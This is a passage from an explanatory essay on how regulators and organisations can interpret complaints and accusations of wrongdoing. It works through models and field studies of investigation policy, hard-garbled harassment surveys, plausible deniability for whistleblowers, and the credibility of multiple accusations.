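| Corrupt officials | 0 | 30 |

The malicious clerks stop lying because an accusation no longer makes an investigation more likely. The other 30 officials become corrupt because, as in the previous section, a high baseline rate makes them lose more by being honest. Each now loses 2.70 by being honest and 1.00 by being corrupt. Under the old policy, each lost 0.45 by being honest and 0.60 by being corrupt. An agency that applied the earlier rule to these figures would announce that corruption had fallen by at least 40 points.

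Complaints are easier to interpret when no clerk is malicious and investigations do not hurt honest officials. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that, in this case, an agency that investigates more while lowering λ can only reduce corruption. A fall in complaints then proves that corruption has fallen, and there are never more complaints than corrupt officials. But an agency can rarely be sure that both conditions hold.

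The British accounting regulator's policy change also lowered λ, so the rise in complaints that followed does not show whether false accounting became more or less common.

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) finds a similar problem in a model where offenders bribe inspectors to destroy evidence. When inspectors' pay changes, total reports can rise or fall, and in either case crime may have increased or decreased. The paper cites a study of India by Iyer and colleagues, in which having more women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women but fewer actual crimes.

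They also found a way to use reports gathered under a single policy, provided that inspectors already earn different wages and offenders do not know who earns what. Suppose inspectors on low, medium and high wages report crimes at 4%, 10% and 20% of the sites they visit, and the medium wage is halfway between the other two. Replacing a medium-wage inspector with one who is equally likely to be on the low or high wage would cost the same on average. If offenders offered the same bribes as before, the reporting rate for that post would rise from 10% to 12%, because inspectors would refuse bribes more often. Crime would become less profitable, so a small shift toward low and high wages should reduce it. After a larger shift, offenders would change their bribes, and the agency would need new figures.

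### Get people to complain, then scale up

Chassang and Padró i Miquel turn their result into a rule of thumb for agencies. The agency should first lower λ until people are willing to complain, then raise both investigation rates by the same proportion until complaints have fallen far enough.

The order matters because the agency learns nothing from scaling up if everyone is too frightened to complain. At rates of 1% and 50%, λ is 50, and corrupt officials may silence all their clerks. If the agency doubles both rates and still receives no complaints, its lower bound on the fall in corruption is zero. The starting rates must also be low enough to raise, since the agency cannot investigate more than 100% of accused officials. An agency that starts at 5% and 25% can quadruple both rates, while one that starts at 20% and 100% can only compare those rates with lower ones.

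Scaling up may cost less than it seems, because accusations fall. In the first example, the agency starts by investigating 25% of the officials whose clerks accuse them, who make up 30% of the total, and 5% of the rest. That is 11% of all officials. After it doubles both rates, it investigates only 14.8%, because there are fewer accusations. For every 100 officials, it carries out 3.8 more investigations and prevents at least 18 officials from being corrupt. The change is therefore worthwhile if the harm done by one corrupt official is more than about a fifth of the cost of one investigation.

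Complaints are much better evidence that enforcement works than that an organisation is clean. Suppose only 5% of officials are corrupt even under the weakest enforcement the agency tries. Stronger enforcement can then make at most 5% of officials reform. Complaint figures can prove that officials are honest only when those officials reform, so the agency cannot use them to prove that more than 5% are honest, even though 95% were honest all along.

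### Before officials adapt

Clerks may respond to a new policy sooner than officials do. If officials have not yet changed their conduct or their threats, doubling both rates leaves the number of complaints unchanged. An agency that sees no change in the first few months should not conclude that the policy has failed.

Other experiments are more useful in this period. For example, the agency can raise the baseline rate alone. Silence then protects a frightened clerk less, so she may complain. If no clerk is malicious, and officials know this, all the new complaints concern corrupt officials whose clerks had been silent, so the increase is a lower bound on how much corruption had gone unreported.

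Raising only the investigation rate for accused officials can instead show the minimum share of clerks who are malicious. A clerk whom a corrupt official has frightened into silence expects an investigation to hurt her, so she has even less reason to accuse him when an accusation is more likely to cause one. If investigations of corrupt officials do not reveal who accused them, any new complaints must come from malicious clerks, whose share is therefore at least as large as the increase.

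### Several reporters

The method also works when several people observe each official, as long as the agency raises the investigation rate for every combination of reports by the same factor. With two clerks, the agency might investigate 5% of officials when neither complains, 15% when one does and 25% when both do, then double all three rates.

The agency should compare the whole pattern of complaints, since the total can hide a change:

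| Clerks who complain about an official | Share of officials before | Share of officials after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One | 40% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 20% |

There are 60 complaints per 100 officials both before and after, but the three shares changed by 10, 20 and 10 points. Each official who moves from one row to another changes two of the shares, so we halve the sum of these changes, which gives 20. At least 20% of officials have therefore stopped being corrupt.

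The proof again assumes that the clerks settle on the equilibrium that suits the official best. If a scandal in the news encouraged them all to speak at once, the number of complaints could change without any change in corruption.

### A few hard measurements

Even a small amount of hard evidence can help with both the single-policy problem and doubts about the model. Suppose the agency receives complaints about 30% of officials and can thoroughly audit 100 of them. It audits 50 chosen at random from those accused by their clerks and 50 chosen at random from the rest, and finds that 20 of the first group and 5 of the second are corrupt. It can then estimate that 19% of all officials are corrupt (40% of the accused 30%, plus 10% of the other 70%). The estimate is rough, since 5 corrupt officials in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true share among the unaccused of about 3% to 22%.

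The agency can also use the audits to interpret individual complaints. Clerks appear to accuse about 63% of corrupt officials and 22% of honest ones, so a complaint has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. These figures apply only to the current policy.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend direct measurements partly to test their own theory. If audits before and after both rates doubled showed that corruption had fallen by only 5 points, when complaints implied at least 18, the agency would have good reason to doubt the model. But the audits would have to not look like investigations, or they would raise the baseline rate and change λ, which the test is supposed to hold fixed.

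## How can reporters be given plausible deniability?

An agency can learn little from complaint numbers if frightened people never complain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's random investigations protect a reporter because they give the accused another explanation for being investigated. An organisation can get a similar effect more cheaply by adding random errors to its complaint records. The idea goes back to 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a way of asking survey questions that people are afraid to answer truthfully.

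### A die that only the respondent sees

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses a die. Each respondent rolls it where the interviewer cannot see. If she rolls a 1 or a 2, she says "yes" whatever the truth is. Otherwise, she answers truthfully. Anyone who says "yes" can claim she rolled a 1 or a 2.

The interviewer cannot tell what a single answer means, but he can work out the total. If π is the probability that the die forces a "yes", then

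true share = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

Suppose supervisors have harassed 100 of a firm's 1,000 workers. About 333 workers roll a 1 or a 2 and say "yes". Of the other 667, about 67 say "yes" because they have been harassed. The recorded share of "yes" answers is 40%, and the formula gives (40% − 33.3%) / 66.7%, or 10%.

However, the method relies on unharassed workers who roll a 1 or a 2 falsely saying "yes", which could get them into trouble. They can say "no" instead without anyone knowing. If a fifth of them do this, the number of "yes" answers falls from 400 to 340 and the estimate falls from 10% to 1%. If they all do it, only the 100 harassed workers say "yes", and the formula gives an impossible estimate of −35%.

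Ignoring the die also removes the protection. When everyone follows the die, a quarter of the "yes" answers come from harassed workers. When half of the unharassed workers ignore a forced "yes", that share rises to 40%. This makes a "yes" more incriminating and gives more people a reason to ignore the die, until only workers with a real complaint say "yes". They are then as exposed as if the interviewer had asked them directly. A supervisor can speed this up by telling his team to say "no" whatever they roll. For this reason, Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, predicted that randomised response would be no better than a direct question.

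### Letting the system make the errors

Hard garbling moves the randomization from the respondent to the system. The system records every "yes" as a "yes" but also turns a random share π of the "no" answers into recorded complaints. The same formula recovers the share of workers who complained. If π is 20% and 100 of 1,000 workers complain, the system adds about 180 complaints from the 900 who said "no". The recorded share is 28%, and (28% − 20%) / 80% is again 10%.

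A worker cannot undo this by disobeying. Even if everybody says "no", about 200 records will show a complaint, so the first worker who does complain will not stand out.

In the model of Boudreau and colleagues, hard garbling makes complaining safer and silence less safe. Suppose a harassed worker gains 1 from speaking out and 2 from having a complaint on record. If she is asked directly, a recorded complaint proves that she complained, and her expected loss from a leak is 8. Complaining would leave her 5 worse off, so she does not complain. With hard garbling, the system records some "no" answers as complaints, and only 100 of the 280 recorded complaints are real. If her expected loss is proportional to her supervisor's suspicion, it falls to 2.9, and she gains about 0.1 by complaining. She complains, because saying "no" would leave her about 0.2 worse off on average, since the system might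 record a complaint anyway.

The errors make the total less precise, but the organisation can reduce this loss by choosing in advance exactly 200 workers whose records will show a complaint whatever they say. The only remaining uncertainty is how many of the 200 would have complained anyway. In this example, the typical error in the estimate falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5. Fixing the number within each team also gives better figures for individual supervisors, but it weakens the protection. A supervisor who sees three complaints in his team's records, and knows that the system adds at most two, can tell that at least one is real.

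Workers also have to trust the organisation to garble the answers as promised. Boudreau and colleagues accept that randomised response may be better for a one-off survey by strangers, because respondents can see their own die. *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* proposes another solution, which uses cryptography to make respondents' answers follow the intended probabilities.

### Randomised response did better than expected

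Chassang and Zehnder compared the methods in laboratory experiments. Hard garbling produced more informative reports than direct questions, as they had predicted. But randomised response also worked, and much better than the theory predicted. They could explain this with a standard model of players who reason imperfectly.

When players in further experiments could learn from other people's results, their behaviour moved towards the theoretical equilibrium. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations could not use randomised response systematically, because employees who answer the same survey every year can learn in this way too.

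Some players also made false accusations. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024), the published version of the study, reports that these caused a small but persistent bias in the estimated effect of the survey method. Such a bias can arise when one method attracts more false accusations than another, because the recovery formula counts false accusations as true.

Other studies of randomised response have had mixed results. *Eliciting private information with noise* (2019) found that the method made laboratory subjects more truthful, even when the truth made them look worse. The subjects' behaviour best fitted equilibria in which answers are informative but not always true. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found in nine experiments that the method could produce lower estimates than direct questions, because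 respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission.

### The garment workers' survey

Boudreau and colleagues ran a field test of hard garbling with workers from two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The trial's registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, gives its dates as September to November 2021. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether, in the past year, the worker's line supervisor had threatened her, hurt her physically or harassed her sexually. Workers could answer "yes" without saying which acts had occurred.

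The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling with π at 20%. Interviewers told the hard garbling group that the system would record some "no" answers as "yes". One interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers, so the researchers dropped all her interviews. After one other exclusion, they analysed 2,143 interviews.

| Supervisor's behaviour | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
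|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases are so large partly because very few workers in the comparison group, which had no other protective measures, reported physical or sexual harassment. Among all workers who answered direct questions, including those with other protective measures, 1.9% reported physical harassment and 2.8% reported sexual harassment. With hard garbling, the figures were 5.7% and 7.7%, increases of about 200% and 175%. The increase in percentage points is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 7 points for physical harassment.

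Some interviewers first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies, and some left out questions that would identify her team. Neither of these other measures had a clear effect overall. Hard garbling raised reports of threats by about 12 percentage points among men but only 3 among women, who made up four-fifths of the sample.

Garbled answers can also show how complaints are spread across teams. Suppose the system independently changes each "no" to "yes" with 20% probability and never changes a "yes". A team of seven with no real complaints then has a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of having no recorded complaints, while a team with a real complaint always has at least one. If 10% of seven-person teams had no recorded complaints, about 48% would have no real ones. Boudreau and colleagues adapted this kind of method to their way of garbling and estimated that at least one worker reported sexual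 harassment in 40% of teams. Only 8% of those teams had a second worker who reported it. Dismissing a few supervisors would therefore not have solved the problem, and a firm that waited for two complaints before acting would have missed most of the cases.

### Were the extra reports true?

Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody reported harassment that had not happened. They consider this reasonable because complaining carries a stigma and few workers complained when asked directly. But if about one in twenty unharassed workers had said "yes" by mistake or out of malice, that would explain the whole increase in reports of sexual harassment.

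The researchers looked for signs of both misunderstanding and malice. About 9% of the workers in the hard-garbling group got at least one of two questions about the method wrong. When the researchers counted all these workers' answers as "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. To look for malice, they compared workers by schooling. Those with at least eight years could hope to become supervisors themselves, so they had more to gain from a supervisor's downfall. The effect was not consistently larger among them than among the other workers.

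Workers might also have responded to the script, which assured them that it was safe to report an issue, rather than to the garbling. The interviewers therefore asked everyone one more sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the hard-garbling group were no more likely to say "yes". This suggests that the script had not simply made them more willing to complain about anything, though Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot settle the matter. None of these tests compares a worker's answer with what her supervisor did.

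*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025), the analysis plan for a follow-up trial, proposes asking workers about fatal accidents at their factories and comparing the answers with newspaper reports. If hard garbling raises reports of deaths that never occurred, it probably causes false reports of harassment too, most likely because it confuses workers.

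The plan covers 5,377 workers and compares direct questions with garbling rates of 20% and 1%, keeping the reassurances as similar as possible. The 1% rate gives workers much less deniability. If 2% of workers complain, about two-thirds of recorded complaints are real at the 1% rate, compared with 9% at the 20% rate. More reports at the higher rate would suggest that workers understand the protection. Similar numbers of reports at the two rates would be harder to interpret, since workers may value any deniability or may want their complaints to be more informative.

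The plan also says the researchers have replicated the original increase in a community survey and a pilot. Boudreau's (2026) registry entry for the new trial, last updated in January 2026, gives an end date of 31 March 2026 and lists no results.

### When an audit gives the reporter away

Garbled records protect a reporter if they leak. But an organisation can often learn about a report without a leak, because it sees whom the regulator audits. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) consider an auditor who receives confidential reports about several organisations and audits one at a time. They assume the audited organisation knows everything except whether one particular report exists, and tries to work this out from the sequence of audits.

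The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, a standard from computer science that limits how much one piece of data can affect what outsiders see. Suppose two histories of reports are identical except that one contains a single extra report. The auditor's method meets the guarantee if the probability of any set of audit sequences differs by at most δ between the two histories.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the organisation uses some rule to decide from the audits whether an employee reported it. If it would accuse her 20% of the time when she had kept quiet, it can accuse her at most 30% of the time when she had reported it. If the organisation initially thinks a report is as likely as not, the audits can raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%. This limit applies to the whole sequence of audits, so watching for longer does not raise it.

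The obvious method is a version of randomised response for the auditor. With probability q she audits the organisation with the most reports, and otherwise she picks one at random. Suppose there are ten organisations and no reports, so each has a 10% chance of an audit. One report puts an organisation in the lead and raises its chance by 0.9q. To keep the increase within 0.1, q must be no more than 11%.

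The auditor therefore has to choose at random at least 89% of the time, and nine-tenths of those choices miss the most-reported organisation. So she misses it at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if she ignores the reports. This holds even when the organisation leads by 100 reports, because the method does not depend on the size of the lead.

### Adding noise to the counts

Richter and Kusner instead propose adding random noise to the number of reports about each organisation and auditing the one with the highest noisy count. The noise can hide a single report but not a large lead. After an audit, the auditor resets that organisation's count to zero and starts again with new noise.

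A report stays in an organisation's count until that organisation is next audited, so it may influence many decisions. To keep the total leakage within δ, Richter and Kusner use private continual counting, which links the noise from one round to the next. The noise needed grows slowly with the number of audits planned. At the first audit, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 6.3 reports if the auditor plans 100 audits, and 7.2 if she plans 1,000. If an organisation goes unaudited through all 100 rounds, the standard deviation for its count reaches about 10.

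The table applies their formulas to the first of 100 audits, assuming ten organisations, δ = 0.1 and equal numbers of reports about the other nine.

| Lead of the most-reported organisation | Chance of missing it with noisy counts | Chance of missing it with randomised selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 87% | at least 80% |
| 5 reports | 72% | at least 80% |
| 10 reports | 46% | at least 80% |
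| 20 reports | 8% | at least 80% |
| 30 reports | less than 1% | at least 80% |

Noisy counts are a great improvement when dozens of people report the same organisation, but a lone report has little effect. The guarantee of deniability requires this, because a single report that made an audit much more likely would also be easy to detect.

The protection also applies to each report separately. An employee who files five reports with δ at 0.1 has a combined limit of 0.5, so an organisation that began with even odds could guess correctly up to 75% of the time. Richter and Kusner assume that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and they tested the method only in simulations. The method cannot help if the audit is so narrow that its subject reveals who complained.

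### Costly retaliation or undetectable reports?

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's policy lets the accused become quite suspicious that someone has reported him, provided that he would lose too much by acting on his suspicion. Whether he would depends, in their model, on the intervention ratio λ. Richter and Kusner instead limit the difference between the probabilities with and without a report. A rule can do well by one of these measures and badly by the other.

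| Rule | Probability if she reports | Probability if she does not | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the earlier example of the official and his clerk | 50% | 5.2% | 44.8 points | 9.6 |
| Hard garbling at 20% (complaint on record) | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 5 |
| Few investigations, all after accusations | 10% | 0% | 10 points | infinite |
| Many investigations, with or without accusations | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 1.25 |

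Under the first rule, an official who thought there was a 50% chance that the clerk had accused him would be 91% sure of it after an investigation. The clerk is then safe only if punishing her costs him as much as the agency believes. Limiting the difference protects her without any assumption about his costs or temper, so it is the safer standard when the official is vindictive or the agency knows little about him.

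But a small difference is not enough by itself. The third rule meets the guarantee with δ at 0.1, yet its baseline rate is zero, so the official again loses nothing by silencing the clerk. Richter and Kusner's noisy counts avoid this problem. When the lead is one report, reporting raises the chance of an audit from 10% to about 13%, a ratio of only 1.3.

Protecting a single witness this way requires many investigations. To deter the official in the earlier example, the agency must investigate at least 50% of accused officials. If the investigation rates for accused and unaccused officials can differ by at most 10 percentage points, it must also investigate at least 40% of those not accused. That means 400 investigations for every 1,000 honest officials, compared with about 52 under Chassang and Padró i Miquel's policy. Noisy counts can direct audits more efficiently when many people report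 the same organisation, but one witness cannot produce a lead of 20 reports.

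## Do several accusations confirm each other?

Suppose employees are five times as likely to accuse a guilty manager as an innocent one. If one manager in ten is guilty, one accusation raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 36%. A second, independent accusation raises it to 74%, because the two have a combined likelihood ratio of 5 × 5 = 25.

This calculation works for witnesses who simply report what they know, like those who named the thief in the earlier example. But someone thinking of accusing a powerful person will often wonder whether anyone else will come forward. When deciding how many people to harm, the accused may also have considered whether they would come forward.

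### Two accusations about two offences

Accusers often describe different events. Suppose a defendant is charged with two unrelated offences, and there is an 80% probability that he committed each one. A court that must be 90% sure of a specific offence will acquit him of both, although the probability that he committed at least one is 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). The legal scholars Harel and Porat argued in 2009 that courts should sometimes combine the probabilities from separate charges and convict such a defendant.

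*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how adding up charges can backfire. In its model, a potential offender has two opportunities to commit an offence, each seen by a different witness, who may also be the victim. The witnesses decide separately whether to accuse him, and a judge then decides whether to convict. Each witness wants him convicted if he is guilty, but she may also like or dislike him for other reasons. If she accuses him and the judge acquits him, he retaliates.

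Suppose the judge adds up the charges against a man and the penalty is very severe. If a single accusation could lead to a conviction, two would guarantee one, because each makes it more likely that he committed an offence. Nobody would then risk offending. But if nobody offended, the judge would have no reason to believe any accusation, and people could safely offend again. Pei and Strulovici prove that, in equilibrium, the judge always acquits a man with one accuser and sometimes convicts a man with two.

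The offender therefore has a good reason to stop at one offence. His victim knows this, so she expects the other witness to have nothing to report and fears facing retaliation alone. A witness who saw nothing has more reason than the victim to expect that the other witness is a victim who will accuse him. If she has a grudge and accuses him falsely, she is more likely to find support than a real victim is.

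For example, suppose the offender gains 1 from each offence and loses 100 if convicted, and the judge must be 90% sure. A witness gains 2 from the conviction of a man she saw commit an offence, and loses 0.1 from retaliation. Her other feelings about him average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Pei and Strulovici's equations then give these results:

| | Judge adds up the charges | Judge considers each charge separately |
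|---|---|---|
| People who commit at least one offence | 77% | 25% |
| Witnesses who accuse after seeing an offence | 38% | 27% |
| Witnesses who accuse after seeing nothing | 14% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of an accusation for the offence it describes | 2.7 | 59 |
| Chance of conviction after one accusation | 0% | 3.7% |
| Chance of conviction after two accusations | 29% | 7.4% |

When the judge adds up the charges, a victim thinks there is a 14% chance that the other witness will accuse the defendant, while a witness who saw nothing puts the chance at 29%. The defendant never commits more than one offence, so at least one of two accusations must be false, and their separate likelihood ratios cannot be multiplied. Together, the accusations have a likelihood ratio of 2.7 for the claim that he committed an offence, rather than the 7.2 that multiplying would give.

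A harsher penalty increases the contrast. With a penalty of about 320 instead of 100, 79% of people offend when the judge adds up the charges, but only 9% when she considers them separately. Pei and Strulovici prove that, as the penalty rises, accusations become uninformative under the first rule and almost conclusive under the second.

Having more witnesses does not help a judge who adds up the charges against a defendant. If the penalty is severe enough, she convicts only when all the witnesses accuse him, and their combined testimony becomes weaker as their number grows. This happens because each witness becomes more likely to accuse him, which adds false accusations, and not because witnesses rely on one another to come forward.

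### How to make the accusations informative again

When the judge considers each charge separately, an accusation about one offence does not help to prove another. A conviction is twice as likely with two accusers as with one, so the offender gains nothing by limiting himself to one victim. What one witness saw is then no evidence of what the other saw, and a victim has no special reason to expect to be the only one.

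The risk of retaliation makes accusations more credible in this case. A witness who saw nothing will take the risk only if she has a very strong grudge, while a victim also wants to see a guilty man convicted. Without that risk, the likelihood ratio in the example would fall from 59 to about 2, because half of the witnesses who saw nothing would accuse him out of dislike, though that share is surely too high for most workplaces.

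Judges may find it hard to consider charges separately. Pei and Strulovici compare two defendants. The first has a 49.5% probability of having committed each of two offences but certainly did not commit both, so he is 99% likely to be guilty of one of them. The second has a 51% probability of having committed a single offence. If the standard of proof for each charge is 50%, the judge must acquit the first defendant and convict the second. A company or a political party would probably find it even harder to retain the first defendant than a judge would to acquit him.

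If the judge cannot avoid adding up the charges, a smaller penalty may help. In an intermediate range of penalties, one accusation can be enough for a conviction, and a second adds less to the risk than the first. Someone willing to commit one offence might then as well commit two. Victims can therefore expect support from each other, which makes their accusations more informative. Fewer people offend as a result, but those who do have more victims. The right penalty also depends on how much the offender gains, which a court can seldom measure.

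Pei and Strulovici find that their main result holds under several changes to the model. If some people would never offend, the rest still do so at a high rate. Penalties for accusations later found to be false do not restore the evidential value of accusations either. Accusations can be more informative, however, if witnesses care enough about telling the truth. If telling the truth about an offence is worth half as much to a witness as avoiding retaliation, the limit on an accusation's likelihood ratio at a 90% standard of proof is about 2.6, instead of 1.

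The most doubtful assumption is that offenders work out how accusations will add up and limit their offences accordingly. Pei and Strulovici themselves think that abusers before the MeToo movement probably underestimated the consequences of their behaviour. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether real offenders limit themselves this way.

### When offenders keep offending

Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, assume the opposite, that offenders tend to repeat their crimes. A true victim therefore has more reason than a false accuser to expect that someone else can support her. They focus mainly on sexual misconduct that leaves no physical evidence.

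In their model, an offender may harm one person in each of two periods, while an innocent man may meet someone with a grudge. The authorities arrest a man only after two accusations. Victims and false accusers gain equally from an arrest. The hardship of speaking out varies from person to person, but it varies in the same way in both groups, so nobody can identify a true victim by her willingness to bear it.

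Anyone with a complaint will join in once somebody else has accused the man, since a second accusation is enough for an arrest. The difficult decision is whether to go first. If nobody else has a complaint, an accuser who waits avoids the burden of speaking out. But if there is another victim, who might otherwise stay silent too, the first accusation will bring her forward. Lee and Suen prove that going first becomes more attractive as the chance of another accuser rises. True victims are therefore more likely to speak out promptly.

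Lee and Suen give an example in which the probability that another accuser exists is 60% if the man is an offender and 20% if he is innocent. Their equation implies that 45% of victims and 17% of false accusers speak out immediately. The article prints 41% for victims, which seems to be a mistake, so the figures below use 45%. If everyone reported immediately, two accusations would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Because victims are more willing than false accusers to go first, two immediate accusations have a ratio of 7.9.

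A late accusation is weaker evidence because, in this example, 83% of false accusers do not speak out at first, compared with 55% of victims. If one of the two accusations is late, the ratio falls to 5.2. So it is rational to trust a late accusation somewhat less, but wrong to dismiss it, since more than half of victims wait.

Requiring two accusations lets many offenders escape arrest. In the example, 280 of every 1,000 offenders harm somebody during the two periods, but the authorities arrest only 84. Most of the others have just one victim. Such a requirement may also have delayed the arrest of Jerry Sandusky, an American football coach who abused children. According to Lee and Suen, the authorities told an accuser in 2008 that they needed more victims before they could charge him, and they did not arrest him until a second report came in 2010.

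Acting on a single accusation would catch more offenders, but it would also make false accusers more likely than victims to speak first. An accuser would no longer need to encourage others to come forward, and a victim who thought there were other victims would have more reason to leave the accusation to them.

The two models differ on whether a true victim or a false accuser has more reason to expect support. The answer probably varies with the offence. Lee and Suen cite a statistic that more than half of alleged rapists have a previous conviction. They do not say for what crime, and a previous conviction may itself make an accusation more likely. An executive considering a single large fraud may behave more like the calculating offender in Pei and Strulovici's model. To tell which model fits better, a receiver would need to know how often each kind of offender repeats the offence, including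 in cases that nobody reported.

### Sealed accusations

An information escrow keeps a victim's accusation sealed until another person accuses the same man, so she doesn't have to go first in public. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, argue that this can reduce the "first-mover disadvantage" that keeps people quiet. Callisto, a service for reporting sexual assault at universities, works this way. By 2018 it was available at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, according to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018).

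The same paper suggests that an escrow can help people who are unsure whether what happened to them was a crime. It also argues that sealed accusations are more credible because the accusers appear to have acted independently. After a public accusation, people may suspect that the next accuser is copying the first.

Lee and Suen reach the opposite conclusion about credibility. In their model, filing a sealed accusation does the accuser almost no harm, and she faces the full consequences of speaking out only if somebody else supports her. Victims and false accusers therefore all file immediately, so the receiver can no longer learn anything from who was willing to go first. Lee explained in the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020): "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect."

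The table continues their example. The last column assumes that one man in ten is an offender.

| Accusations that reach the authorities | Cases per 1,000 offenders | Cases per 1,000 innocent men | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he is an offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two open accusations, both prompt | 54 | 7 | 7.9 | 47% |
| Two open accusations, one late | 30 | 6 | 5.2 | 37% |
| Two accusations from an escrow | 120 | 40 | 3.0 | 25% |

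The escrow brings in 120 true pairs of accusations instead of 84, but also about three times as many false pairs. If the university only opens a careful investigation in response, it may accept more false alarms in return for finding more offenders. But if it requires a likelihood ratio of 4 before it does anything, two sealed accusations will never be enough, and victims will have no reason to file them.

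Lee and Suen leave out copying, which is the main reason to think that sealed accusations are more credible. Suppose a public accusation sometimes attracts a copycat who has no complaint of her own. Assuming first accusers behave as before, pairs of open accusations in the example would lose their advantage only if copycats accused at least half of the men who would otherwise have had a single accuser. This advantage is therefore fairly robust here, but it would be smaller if false accusers were as willing as victims to go first.

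Sealed accusations could be more credible if filing one took a little effort. Suppose an accuser has to sign a detailed statement, and the effort offsets 4% of what she would gain from an arrest. On Lee and Suen's other assumptions, 93% of victims but only 72% of false accusers would file. The likelihood ratio would rise from 3 to 4.9, and the escrow would still produce 103 true pairs per 1,000 offenders.

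An escrow also has to be trustworthy. *Finding Safety in Numbers* points out that users may fear that a powerful man could force it to reveal their names. Even if one victim trusts the escrow, it cannot match her accusation unless another victim trusts it too. Pei and Strulovici add that if an accusation might leak, the accuser again risks retaliation, and the problems of their original model return.

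### When colleagues have to back the report

An investigator may also look at whether colleagues support an accuser. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). A member of staff reports a problem, and each colleague decides whether to support the report. Managers cannot observe how serious the problem is, so they judge by the share of colleagues who support the report, and uphold it only if that share is large enough.

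Supporting a true report can be risky. A colleague who gives evidence may have to explain what she did herself, and if the managers reject the report she may suffer for having backed it. Ercole derives the lowest severity at which colleagues will support a report:

lowest severity = [k + h + d × s / (1 − s)] / B

Here k is the effort a colleague makes to support the report, h is the harm she expects from scrutiny of her own conduct, and s is the share of support that managers require. If the managers reject the report, she is better off by d for having kept quiet. If they uphold it, she gains B per unit of severity for having supported it. The fraction s / (1 − s) appears because a colleague who is exactly undecided between supporting the report and keeping quiet considers every level of support equally likely, so she thinks the report will fail with probability s.

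Suppose k and B are 1, h and d are 2, and managers require support from half of the staff. Colleagues then support a report only if the problem's severity is above 5. If managers require support from three-quarters of the staff, the minimum rises to 9. Since colleagues have almost the same information, support rises from nearly none of them just below the minimum to nearly all of them just above it. A manager who takes colleagues' silence as evidence that a report is malicious will therefore dismiss many true reports. Silence is least informative when the problem involves the whole department, because everyone then has something to fear from an investigation.

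Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence. If the amnesty reduced h to zero, the minimum severity in the first case would fall from 5 to 3.

Rejected reports can also make later ones less credible. A new manager may find an old complaint marked "unsubstantiated" without knowing whether anyone investigated it. Suppose she thinks the trust is equally likely to have a good reporting culture, in which 80% of reports are true, or a bad one, in which 20% are. If she believes her predecessors investigated half of all reports, each "unsubstantiated" report multiplies the odds of a good culture by two-thirds. After five of them, she expects only 27% of new reports to be true, instead of 50%, even if nobody investigated any of the five.

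These results depend on strong assumptions. Ercole assumes that true reports tend to attract more support than malicious ones, rather than deriving this from the colleagues' choices. He also assumes that colleagues form their own impressions of the problem and accurately predict how others will respond. He illustrates the theory with real cases but does not test the model on data. In one case, consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised concerns about deaths of newborn babies and had to apologise in writing to the nurse they had reported. One test of the model would be to compare trusts that offer an amnesty with similar trusts that do not, and see whether more supporting witnesses come forward where there is an amnesty.

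Ercole also argues that protecting whistleblowers from dismissal can increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers uphold, because the protection does not cover their colleagues. But in his model, reporting always takes some effort, so someone certain of rejection would stay silent even with perfect protection. Any additional reports must therefore come from people who think they might succeed, and they are mistaken if their colleagues will not support them.

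## Do rewards and legal protection produce truer reports?

Governments encourage more people to report wrongdoing by protecting them from dismissal or paying them. Both measures make it easier to report a guilty firm, but can also make it easier to accuse an innocent one.

### The reporter's decision

If we leave aside what her colleagues do, an employee reports her firm when

expected reward + moral motive > expected retaliation

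The expected reward is the payment multiplied by the chance that the reporter will get it. Expected retaliation is the harm the firm could do to her multiplied by the chance that it will. The moral motive is what an investigation of the firm is worth to her, expressed in money. A malicious reporter has a grudge instead, while someone who is honestly mistaken may have as strong a moral motive as a real witness.

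In the first example, 100 of 1,000 firms break a safety rule. Suppose that one employee at each firm is considering reporting it for a violation, and that each expects retaliation to cost her $50,000. At the violators, an investigation is worth $60,000 to 30 of these employees, $30,000 to another 30 and $10,000 to the other 40. At the innocent firms, 135 employees have a grudge or have made a mistake, and an investigation is worth $60,000 to 27 of them and $30,000 to the other 108. It is worth nothing to the remaining 765. Without rewards or protection, only the employees who value an investigation at $60,000 speak up, so the regulator receives 30 true reports and 27 false ones, as before.

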